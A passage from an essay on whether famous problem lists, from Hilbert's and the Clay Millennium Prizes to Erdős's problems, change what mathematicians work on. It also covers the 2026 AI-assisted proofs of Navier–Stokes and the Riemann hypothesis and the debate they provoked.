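More seriously, we rarely hear from people who failed. Ten people, five logicians and five number theorists, came to the first meeting of a seminar on the tenth problem that Matiyasevich organised in Leningrad. Attendance soon fell to one. Nobody seems to have recorded why the others came, what they gave up to try the problem or what they did next. We know about Serre's failure because he became famous for other work and interviewers asked him about his life. Robinson believed that mathematicians should report their failures as well as their successes, and described a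 year in the 1950s when she worked on fluid flow and proved nothing. If many capable people lost years like that to Hilbert's problems, we couldn't tell from solvers' accounts.

### New mathematicians or the same ones moved?

Suppose a famous problem attracts ten doctoral students, two who would otherwise have left mathematics and eight who would have written theses on neighbouring subjects. Mathematics gains two people, and the neighbouring subjects lose eight theses. Even the two recruits may not be a net gain if the number of university posts is fixed, because each may take a post that another mathematician would have had.

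Nearly all the testimony about listed problems concerns people who were already working in mathematics when they turned to the problem. Robinson was finishing her doctorate when she heard Tarski's question, Matiyasevich already had his first results in logic, and Serre was a topologist. Wiles comes closest to having been drawn into mathematics by a problem, but he already loved mathematical problems before he found the book, and he says that other boys at his school were just as likely to become mathematicians. Fermat's problem may only have determined what kind of mathematician he became. At Oxford he resented the time he had to spend on applied mathematics and logic, because he wanted to do only number theory.

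To tell the two effects apart, someone would have to ask students at the start of their doctorates what attracted them and what else they had considered, then follow all of them, including those who gave up. Asking early would also avoid relying on memories that may have changed since. For the past, one could compare the number of people entering a listed subject with the numbers entering neighbouring subjects and mathematics as a whole. If fewer people entered the neighbouring subjects while the total stayed the same, the list was drawing people away from them.

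Solving a famous problem might provide another test, since the problem can no longer attract people who hope to solve it first. Wiles told NOVA that Fermat's problem had drawn many people into mathematics, and that some had complained to him about losing it. If he was right, fewer students should have chosen number theory after 1994 than otherwise would have. But the publicity for his proof probably attracted students too, and counting new number theorists could not separate the two effects.

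## The Millennium Prize Problems, from Perelman to the AI proofs of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the already famous problems on its list. If fame or money influences what mathematicians work on, the effect should be easier to see here than with Hilbert's list, because the prizes are recent and one of the people who chose the problems has described how they did it. Arthur Jaffe, the institute's first president, gives this account in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* (2006).

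### How the institute chose seven problems

Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, founded the institute in 1998 with Landon Clay, a Boston businessman who paid for it. They first planned to publish 50 problems in a book and then to single out at most twelve. Andrew Wiles, who sat on the institute's scientific board, questioned whether an open process was wise, since influential mathematicians who felt ignored might try to undermine the project. In autumn 1999 the four board members (Wiles, Jaffe, Alain Connes and Edward Witten) began choosing the problems themselves, mostly by telephone and with advice from trusted colleagues.

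Each of the four submitted a personal list. As Jaffe remembers it, all of the lists included the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture. The board added P versus NP after concluding that computer scientists and logicians both regarded it as the most important open question in their fields. The board usually preferred the simplest form of a question, so it chose the Poincaré conjecture over William Thurston's geometrization conjecture, a much broader claim that includes Poincaré's as a special case. Jaffe says a different board would have chosen a different list.

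| Problem | What it asks | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without a boundary can shrink to a point, is the space a three-dimensional sphere? | Proved in 2002–03 |
| Navier–Stokes | Can a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reach infinite speed in a finite time? | Settled in September 2026: it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it |
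| Riemann hypothesis | Do the prime numbers follow their predicted distribution as closely as possible? | Proved in November 2026 |
| P versus NP | If a computer can check the solutions to a problem quickly, can it also find them quickly? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a certain function reveal how many independent rational solutions an elliptic curve has? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of spaces defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller spaces of the same kind? | Open |
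| Yang–Mills | Do the quantum equations behind the nuclear forces make mathematical sense, and do they imply a smallest positive mass (the "mass gap")? | The mass gap is open |

The size of the prize was decided late. Jaffe had wanted a fund that grew every year and paid each solver a share, so that a late solution would earn much more than an early one. Then the publisher Faber & Faber offered a million dollars for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture within two years, to promote a novel. Jaffe worried that this would draw attention away from the institute's prizes, and in April 2000 he suggested offering $7 million from the start. He thought it unlikely that many of the problems would be solved soon. The sum was therefore meant to impress the public, and nothing in his account suggests that the board asked how much money it would take to change a mathematician's plans.

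The rules deliberately make the process slow. A solver has to publish the solution and then wait two years for other mathematicians to accept it before the institute will ask experts for their opinions. Jaffe's first draft, from June 1998, also said that only individuals, not organisations, could receive the prize. *Clay Mathematics Institute $1,000,000 Prize problems*, a post to a mailing list from May 2000, notes that for most of the problems only a positive answer guaranteed the full prize. The post also describes the choice of problems as rather "mainstream" compared with Hilbert's.

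### Is redirection a fair test?

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes in Paris on 24 May 2000, a century after Hilbert's lecture there, although Jaffe admits that the anniversary occurred to the board only in November 1999. According to the institute's book on the prizes, the board aimed to record some of the hardest problems that mathematicians were already struggling with, rather than to define new challenges as Hilbert had.

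On 4 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute restated its three purposes for the prizes: to make the public aware that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to emphasise the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. Getting mathematicians to change subjects is not among them, so it would be unfair to call the prizes a failure if nobody did.

But emphasising the value of such work has little point unless it leads somebody to do more of it. Jaffe hoped that the prizes might motivate students to attack major problems, and the economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, describes the seven as problems that mathematicians decided "should have more focus". It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the prizes changed what anyone worked on, even if the institute should not be judged by the answer.

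The institute did very well by its own first standard. An Associated Press story about the prizes ran in several hundred American newspapers. So many people tried to read the institute's website that its server failed, and when the American Mathematical Society took over the traffic, the society's site nearly failed too. In less than a year, more than 600 letters, emails and manuscripts arrived from people who believed they could solve at least one of the problems. David Goss, an editor of the *Journal of Number Theory*, told the Boston Globe that at times he was "almost getting more crank stuff than legitimate stuff". Amateurs are the only group the prizes are known to have attracted in that first year, though Jaffe thinks their submissions later declined.

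Some mathematicians disliked the publicity. Anatoly Vershik called the prize money "show business" and thought there were better ways to spend it on public appreciation of mathematics, according to the encyclopedia article *Millennium Prize Problems*.

### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The institute has awarded only one of the seven prizes, to Grigori Perelman of St Petersburg. If money drew anyone to a listed problem, he is the obvious candidate.

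| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1904 | Poincaré asks his question |
| 1982 | Richard Hamilton, an American mathematician, introduces the Ricci flow |
| 1990s | Perelman begins work on the conjecture |
| 2000 | The institute offers the prize |
| 2002–03 | Perelman posts his proof online in three preprints |
| 2006 | He declines the Fields Medal |
| 2010 | The institute awards him the million dollars and he refuses it |

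Hamilton's idea was to let a space change shape gradually until one can recognise it. If g describes the distances in the space, the Ricci flow changes them over time t according to

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric,

where Ric, the Ricci curvature, measures how the space bends. The space contracts where it curves like a sphere and expands where it curves like a saddle, so bumps tend to even out, much as heat spreads through a piece of metal. A round three-dimensional sphere of radius r₀ stays round and shrinks, with r² = r₀² − 4t, until it vanishes at t = r₀²/4. To prove the Poincaré conjecture, one would start with any space that satisfies Poincaré's condition and show that the flow turns it into round spheres.

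Hamilton showed in 1982 that this works if the Ricci curvature is initially positive everywhere. In general it can fail. For example, a space shaped like a dumbbell may pinch off at its thin neck before it becomes round. Hamilton's remedy was to stop the flow, cut the neck, cap the ends and start again, but he couldn't rule out every other way the flow might break down. Perelman found quantities that control the flow well enough to rule these out, and showed that cutting and restarting works.

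The dates make it very unlikely that the prize caused Perelman's work. He started before it existed, using a method from 1982, and posted his first preprint only two and a half years after the announcement. He also ignored the prize's publication rule by never sending the proof to a journal. He proved Thurston's geometrization conjecture, the broader statement that the board had passed over, so the institute's wording of the problem doesn't seem to have influenced him either.

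Perelman's refusal is weaker evidence, because he could have wanted the money in 2000 and still turned it down in 2010. But according to Brilliant's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the reason he gave was that his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's, which has nothing to do with money as such.

The prize may still have affected other people. Perelman's preprints were terse, and several teams spent years working out the details. The institute published one of the full accounts, a book by John Morgan and Gang Tian, in 2007. Its board could award the prize only for an accepted proof, so it had an interest in such work. But even without a prize, mathematicians would surely have checked a promising proof of a conjecture that had been open for almost a century, so the institute's support probably did no more than speed up the checking.

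### Did research on the seven problems increase?

Jaffe, assessing his own project, wrote in 2006 that the prizes had had "a resounding impact" on the number of papers, lectures, courses and conferences about fundamental questions. He gave no counts and conceded that cause and effect are hard to quantify. His evidence on students came from conversations with undergraduates.

Counting papers on the seven problems before and after 2000 would be a start, but the result would be hard to interpret. Wiles's work of the 1990s, for example, had given number theorists powerful new methods for elliptic curves, so research on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would probably have grown after 2000 anyway. Comparing the seven with problems that narrowly missed selection would help. The personal lists that the four board members submitted in 1999 would be ideal for this if they survive. A problem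 on one of those lists but not among the final seven had impressed at least one of the same judges at the same time, and differed mainly in having no prize.

### Why OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes

The best evidence that the Millennium list moved effort comes from 2026, and the effort came from companies. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

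Here p is the pressure, ν the viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion, and f an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The official version of the problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. According to statements A and B, a fluid that starts out smooth stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. According to C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, the motion can break down. The board evidently expected the fluid to stay smooth, since in April 2000 it called the problem "The Navier-Stokes equation has smooth solutions".

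On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid begins at rest. A smooth force creates a vortex that narrows, lengthens and spins ever faster. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. The difficulty was making the very large terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

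OpenAI says it took up the problem after its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had been training a new model for four days, and it was doing better on mathematical tests than any earlier model. They decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others they considered important. Within about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents (copies of the model working together) had shown that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the Millennium problems and moved agents to it from the others. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished 88 hours after the first agents had started.

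The prize money can't have been the attraction. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and the company says it does not intend to claim the prize. The programmer Simon Willison worked out that the roughly 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes come to

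130/300 × $15 million = $6.5 million,

or six and a half times the prize.

The list clearly influenced OpenAI, which wanted a hard test for its model and chose the Clay Institute's problems. It gave the official statements to separate groups of agents, so the wording chosen in 2000 determined what the agents tried to prove. Computing power worth millions of dollars went to these problems largely because they were on the list. Without it, OpenAI would probably still have tried famous problems, and Navier–Stokes might well have been among them. The American mathematician Stephen Smale had put it on his own list in 1998, along with three others of the seven.

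The rumour also mattered, although it was wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. That is not a Millennium problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on the version with a force only after learning of this work. OpenAI replies that it suggested all four statements to its agents and saw none of the pair's work before its release. On both accounts, news of a rival influenced OpenAI's effort, but the company's interest in the rumour depended on the Millennium problems already being recognised as major targets.

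The problem was also close to being solved by then. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. That was eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents had finished, but the two mathematicians could read OpenAI's proof in the meantime, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much time OpenAI gained. Still, they had come close without the proof, so OpenAI more likely brought the result forward by months than by decades.

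### Why Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate, roughly to the square root of x. Up to a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and is off by only 38,000. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps are valid.

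In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a related bound, which the company called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. The famous problem had led to a result nobody asked for, as Fermat's had for Kummer, though on a much smaller scale. The company's post mentions the million-dollar prize, but that does not show it prompted the request.

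Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis because it had fascinated him since childhood. As a student he secretly planned to work on it decades later, and he tried to learn every tool that might be useful. His opportunity came sooner. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) begins the timeline of the proof on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had published, and ends it on 16 November. The result concerned a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Alpöge saw how it might extend to the ordinary primes, and Claude did much of the remaining work.

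There is little sign that the Clay list influenced this. The hypothesis was more famous than either the Clay list or Hilbert's. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that for three decades people had named a proof of it as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. If he is right, its reputation as a test for AI is older than the prize. AI did bring the proof forward a long way, judging by the forecasting site Metaculus, where the projected date was 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July. Alpöge and Claude deserve the credit for that gain, which would probably have been much the same without a list.

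The institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but is not rushing to pay. It says people still have to reach a rigorous understanding of the proof. It wrote its rules when computers played a much smaller part in checking proofs, but says the principles behind them remain valid. Alpöge has so far released only the Lean code. Even if a journal published a readable version immediately, the two-year wait after publication would rule out a prize before late 2028.

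### The Fields medallists' protest

Many mathematicians were unhappy with how AI companies were using famous problems. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medalists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but write that the push to solve them "as a benchmark" harms mathematics.

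The medallists base their argument on the role of famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses" that mathematicians use to measure how well they understand a subject. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Solving the problem was a proxy for the goal of understanding. The medallists fear that if companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, people will lose the ideas and students will lose the problems they learn from. They also complain that rushed announcements omit credit for earlier work.

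If they are right, it matters a good deal for the value of a problem list. When only people solved problems, a list that directed effort to a hard question usually also produced people who understood the answer, whereas an AI company working on the same question may produce only the answer. The declaration offers no measurements of harm, and it appeared too soon to have any. There is some reason for optimism, since two mathematicians, with help from AI, had a stronger result within three months of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

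More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' letter by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He objects to the idea that understanding must come first, because some mathematicians, including himself, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. But he supports the medallists on one point with a story about trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He began by taking differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 have differences 7, 19, 37, whose differences are 12 and 18, which differ by 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n!. This didn't help with Fermat, but he understood the subject much better when a teacher reached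 it years later, so a famous problem can evidently be worth attempting even for someone with no chance of solving it.

Others were less sympathetic to the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that it is itself a discovery if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially difficult for machines. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at the same thing. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects AI to benefit economics enormously, though he finds parts of that future disturbing. He also sees no argument in the declaration for its claim that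 the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

The dispute intensified after OpenAI released hundreds of further mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and that an advisory group on mathematics and AI had told the companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. The complaint is harder to make about the Millennium problems, since the Clay Institute had been offering money for solutions for 26 years. Frank Landymore's *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the disruption but said that the work must continue.

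### The problems that remain

P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the mass gap are still open. OpenAI's agents have tried all four, because the September effort began with every open problem on the list. More than half of the tokens they produced, about 170 billion, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

Bettors expect more attempts on the remaining problems, or at least more successes. In the week after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one prediction market's odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

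## Erdős's problems and small cash prizes

Unlike the Clay Institute, Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions over about sixty years, most of them small enough for a single paper. His prizes ranged from $10 to $10,000.

### How Erdős posed problems

For most of his life Erdős had no permanent job or home. He travelled from one mathematician to the next, staying for a few days or weeks to work together. He posed problems in lectures, letters, conversations and papers. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, with about 500 co-authors. *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a UC San Diego site that his collaborators Fan Chung and Ronald Graham set up, paraphrases his view that a well-chosen problem can "isolate an essential difficulty" and serve as a benchmark for progress.

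Erdős was also good at matching questions to people. At lunch in Budapest in 1959, he asked eleven-year-old Lajos Pósa to show that any n + 1 different whole numbers from 1 to 2n include two with no common factor above 1. Pósa thought for a moment and answered that two of them must be neighbours. (Any six numbers from 1 to 10, for example, include two consecutive ones, and consecutive numbers never share a factor above 1.) Erdős already knew the answer, but within a few years the two were publishing papers together. Erdős often chose problems for people and then worked on the problems with them, whereas Hilbert's readers had to work out for themselves which of the 23 problems suited them.

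### What the money did

The prizes were trivial as pay, since even $1,000 is far below any normal wage for a problem that takes years. But someone who came across one of Erdős's questions in a paper could not easily tell whether it was an exercise or a problem that experts had failed to solve for twenty years, because either may take one line to state. A $500 prize meant that Erdős thought the problem was hard or important. A solution also earned a cheque from Erdős, which many winners framed instead of cashing. Both the signal and the prestige of the cheque depended on his reputation.

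The prize amounts were only as reliable a guide to the problems as Erdős's judgement. When Bloom chose the most difficult and interesting open Erdős problems for a test of AI models, he included many with large prizes. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that he also included many with no prize and left out some with large ones. By this standard, Erdős judged his own problems fairly well, though Bloom knew the amounts when he chose and they may have influenced him.

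### Szemerédi's theorem

In 1936 Erdős and another Hungarian, Paul Turán, asked how many of the numbers from 1 to N one can choose without including k evenly spaced ones, such as 5, 9, 13 for k = 3. Mathematicians call evenly spaced numbers an arithmetic progression and write r_k(N) for the largest possible choice that avoids one of length k. For k = 3, one can take 8 of the first 14 numbers (1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13 and 14), or 57%, but only 27 of the first 100. Erdős and Turán conjectured that the share falls towards zero for every k:

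r_k(N)/N → 0 as N → ∞.

If so, any set that contains a fixed percentage of the whole numbers, however small, contains progressions of every length.

Klaus Roth proved the case k = 3 in 1953. Suppose a set contains a share δ of the numbers up to some large N, but no three-term progression. Roth used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to show that the set's density on some long progression must exceed δ by at least a fixed multiple of δ². Repeating the argument on the part of the set inside that progression raises the density again. The density cannot exceed 1, so if N is large enough, the set must contain a three-term progression. This method does not work for k = 4, because a set can appear random under Fourier analysis and still have many more or fewer four-term progressions than a random set.

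Endre Szemerédi, a younger Hungarian, later recalled that he came to the question after showing Erdős a proof about square numbers. The proof took for granted that dense sets contain four-term progressions, and Erdős told him that nobody had proved this. Szemerédi proved it in 1969. In 1975 he proved the conjecture for every k, and Erdős paid him $1,000.

Szemerédi's proof used an early form of what became his regularity lemma. The lemma is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It guarantees that the points of any large graph can be divided into a limited number of groups so that, between most pairs of groups, the lines are spread about as evenly as if placed at random. The lemma is now a standard tool in graph theory and theoretical computer science, and probably has more uses than the theorem.

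Other mathematicians later proved the theorem by different methods. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg used ergodic theory, which studies how often a changing system returns to an earlier state. He treated shifting a set of numbers by one step as such a system, so that a progression with spacing d corresponds to a state that returns to the same region after d steps, 2d steps and so on. His method soon gave a version of the theorem in several dimensions. In 2001 Gowers published another proof, which extended Roth's argument by using a stricter measure of randomness that he had invented. It gave the first reasonable bound for all k, showing that r_k(N) is at most about N/(log log N)^c, where c is a small positive number that depends on k.

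In 2004 Ben Green and Terence Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the primes contain progressions of every length. The theorem doesn't apply to the primes directly, because their share of the numbers up to N is about 1/log N, which falls to zero as N grows. Green and Tao placed the primes inside a somewhat larger set, where they make up a fixed share, and showed that this set is random enough for a version of the theorem to hold within it.

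Erdős had offered $5,000 for a stronger statement that would also cover the primes. It says that if the reciprocals of the numbers in a set add up to infinity, the set contains progressions of every length. According to Bloom's website, Erdős Problems, it would be enough to show that r_k(N) is at most a constant times N/((log N)(log log N)²). To see why, take a set with no k-term progression and cut it at the powers of 2. Between 2^j and 2^(j+1) it has at most about r_k(2^j) members, each with a reciprocal of at most 1/2^j. Apart from the first few terms, the reciprocals therefore add up to at most

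Σ r_k(2^j)/2^j ≤ C Σ 1/(j (log j)²),

which is finite. Bloom and Olof Sisask proved the case k = 3 in 2020, and Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka greatly improved their bound in 2023. The full problem was still open in August 2026.

The $1,000 prize cannot explain most of this work, because Furstenberg, Gowers, Green and Tao all did theirs after Erdős had paid it. They had other reasons to be interested, including the poor bounds in Szemerédi's proof. The question clearly mattered, and so did Erdős, who told Szemerédi what was missing. But someone else might well have asked the question. In 1927 Bartel van der Waerden proved that if the whole numbers are coloured with finitely many colours, some colour contains progressions of every length. A natural next question is whether the most common colour always does.

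### The $10,000 prize for prime gaps

One of Erdős's largest prizes was for a question about gaps between primes. Near a large number x, the average gap is about log x. In 1938 Robert Rankin proved that infinitely many gaps are larger than

C · log x · (log log x)(log log log log x)/(log log log x)²

for some positive constant C. For decades afterwards, mathematicians managed only to increase C, and Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that it can be as large as one likes. Two solutions appeared within days of each other in August 2014, 18 years after his death. One was by Kevin Ford, Green, Sergei Konyagin and Tao, who used recent results on progressions of primes. The other was by James Maynard, who adapted a method he had developed the year before for small gaps.

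As with Hilbert's seventh problem, two independent proofs suggest that the problem was ready to be solved, so the prize can't have sped up the last step much. It may have had more effect on how people saw the question. The constant in a formula with so many logarithms looks like a technicality, but people could see from the size of the prize that Erdős thought it was important.

### Did Erdős shape combinatorics?

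There is a good case that Erdős changed what researchers worked on. Much of extremal graph theory, the study of how many lines a graph can have before it must contain a given pattern, developed around his questions. So did much of Ramsey theory, the study of how large a structure must be before some order is unavoidable. UC San Diego's site credits work on his problems with steady advances, though Chung and Graham, whose account this is, were his friends.

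But combinatorics was growing anyway, partly because computer science needed it, and Erdős was one of its most productive researchers. He also did more than anyone to develop the probabilistic method, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice has a positive chance of producing it. A student who entered the field in 1970 could have been drawn by his theorems, his methods, his company or his problems, and while he was alive there was hardly any way to separate these influences.

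Erdős's death in 1996 was a partial test of whether mathematicians would keep working on his problems without him. The famous ones, such as those on progressions and prime gaps, continued to attract excellent mathematicians. Many of the others were largely forgotten, and nobody kept a full record of which were still open. Without Erdős to pass them on, publication in his papers was apparently not enough to keep people working on them. They may also have been less interesting, in which case mathematicians were right to neglect them.

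### The database

Bloom's website revived Erdős's problems after his death. Bloom started it with a couple of hundred problems, mainly for his own use, and in August 2025 he added a way for visitors to comment. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), and later work by Quanta Magazine and Willems give counts of the site's contents.

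| Date | Problems listed | Resolved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| Early August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

Of the 576 resolved problems, 336 were proved, 139 were disproved and 101 were answered in some other way. The number of open problems fell by only 40 in a year because Bloom kept adding new ones.

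According to Quanta, 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. From the end of October 2025 to early August 2026, the number of resolved problems rose by about 16 a month. Some of the increase comes from problems that already had a solution when Bloom added them. The rest could be due to the site's growing community or to better AI models, which arrived at about the same time.

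### How much the AI systems found was new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had in fact found existing solutions in the literature. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site only means he is "unaware of a paper which solves it". These searches were still useful. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who describe some of them in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, write that mathematicians had wasted much effort on Erdős problems that were already solved.

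Google DeepMind's run of Gemini on 700 open problems, in December 2025, shows how few of them were easy for AI at that time. The system returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these:

- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading or a faulty version of the question.
- 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

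Nine of the 13 answers were already in the literature, and Feng and colleagues thought that none of the other four was worth a research paper by itself. They attributed the open status of all 13 problems to "obscurity rather than difficulty". A 1981 paper had answered one in a passing remark, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had posed the problem. Another was a variant of a problem from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. A problem outside the 13 has a counterexample that Marshall Hall published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question.

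These cases are the clearest examples of labelling among Erdős's problems, because the people who answered the questions did not know that anyone had asked them and so cannot have been following a list.

The first new solution credited to AI alone came in January 2026, for problem 728, a question about divisibility. Two amateurs in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, obtained it using publicly available models. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a participant in the site's forum skilled at finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none. But Feng and colleagues, including Barreto, say the argument closely follows earlier human work.

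Tao keeps a public record of AI work on the problems, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises up to the end of June. AI had worked with little human help on 57 problems for which nobody had found comparable earlier work, 24 for which people found such work afterwards, and 37 for which they already knew of it. Comparable work therefore existed for roughly half of these problems. The record also includes 116 problems on which people and AI collaborated and 77 on which AI searched the literature.

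Headline counts can also be too high. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which the system had clearly resolved. The others were parts, variants or disputed readings.

### Neglected problems and hard ones

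The easy solutions suggest that listing a problem is not enough to get people to work on it. Feng and colleagues write that nearly all the questions their system answered "could have been easily dispatched by the right expert". Erdős had published them and Bloom had put them online, but the right experts had not tried them or had not noticed that they knew the answer. They had little reason to look, since solving one of the more obscure Erdős problems often goes unnoticed, according to Scientific American.

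Most of the problems needed more than an hour's attention, though, since DeepMind's system failed to answer 687 of the 700 it tried in 2025. AI has also solved problems that people had worked on for decades. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets in which different selections of numbers always have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} or {3, 5, 6, 7}. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ, and offered $500 for an answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this in a run that cost $405.

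That price excludes the cost of failed attempts. The $405 run exceeded the $300 limit in Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, so they did not count it in that test's results. Across all attempts, including further ones with larger budgets, they spent more than $220,000 and the model solved 5 of the 68 conjectures. Problem 1 had always received attention, so its solution is better evidence of the model's ability than of the effects of listing.

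The website did draw more work to Erdős's problems once AI could attempt them. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 conjectures recorded as resolved with substantial help from AI, and 14 of them are connected to Erdős. This is partly because language models have done especially well in number theory and combinatorics, where many of his problems lie. But the site also made it easy for anyone with a chatbot to try a batch of them.

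Machines have partly displaced the people who used to solve Erdős's problems, because a solution brings less prestige if a machine can produce it in an afternoon. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton who has solved a few dozen of the problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results under 372 headings. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. The average result took the equivalent of three hours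 of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and his co-authors very roughly put at $100 to $1,000, a cost in the range of Erdős's ordinary prizes.

In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI does not name the lists from which it took the 4,000 problems, but they evidently went well beyond Erdős's. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) counts 17 fields and describes results on famous problems such as Dorian Goldfeld's 1979 conjecture about elliptic curves. The number of resolved problems in Bloom's database rose by only 11 between early August and 17 October. Either few of the 372 results were about Erdős problems or the database did not yet include them.

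Leech and colleagues also found that the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI may not have used that ranking, but at most 500 of the 4,000 problems can have been on it. The model therefore had results on at least 18% of the ranked problems it tried, compared with 9% of all 4,000. This suggests that its successes were not mainly on obscure questions, whereas DeepMind's had been ten months earlier. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress would show whether neglected problems were still easier than well-studied ones in the same field.

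## Lists that guided a specialty and lists that had little effect

Most problem lists are far less famous than Hilbert's. The Association for Mathematical Research's *Problem Lists*, an online catalogue, links to about 80, most of them limited to one field. Specialists credit Robion Kirby's lists in low-dimensional topology and the Kourovka Notebook in group theory with guiding their research. Two general lists, by the Fields medallist Stephen Smale and the US defence research agency DARPA, are a useful contrast because their authors had fame or money.

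### Kirby's lists

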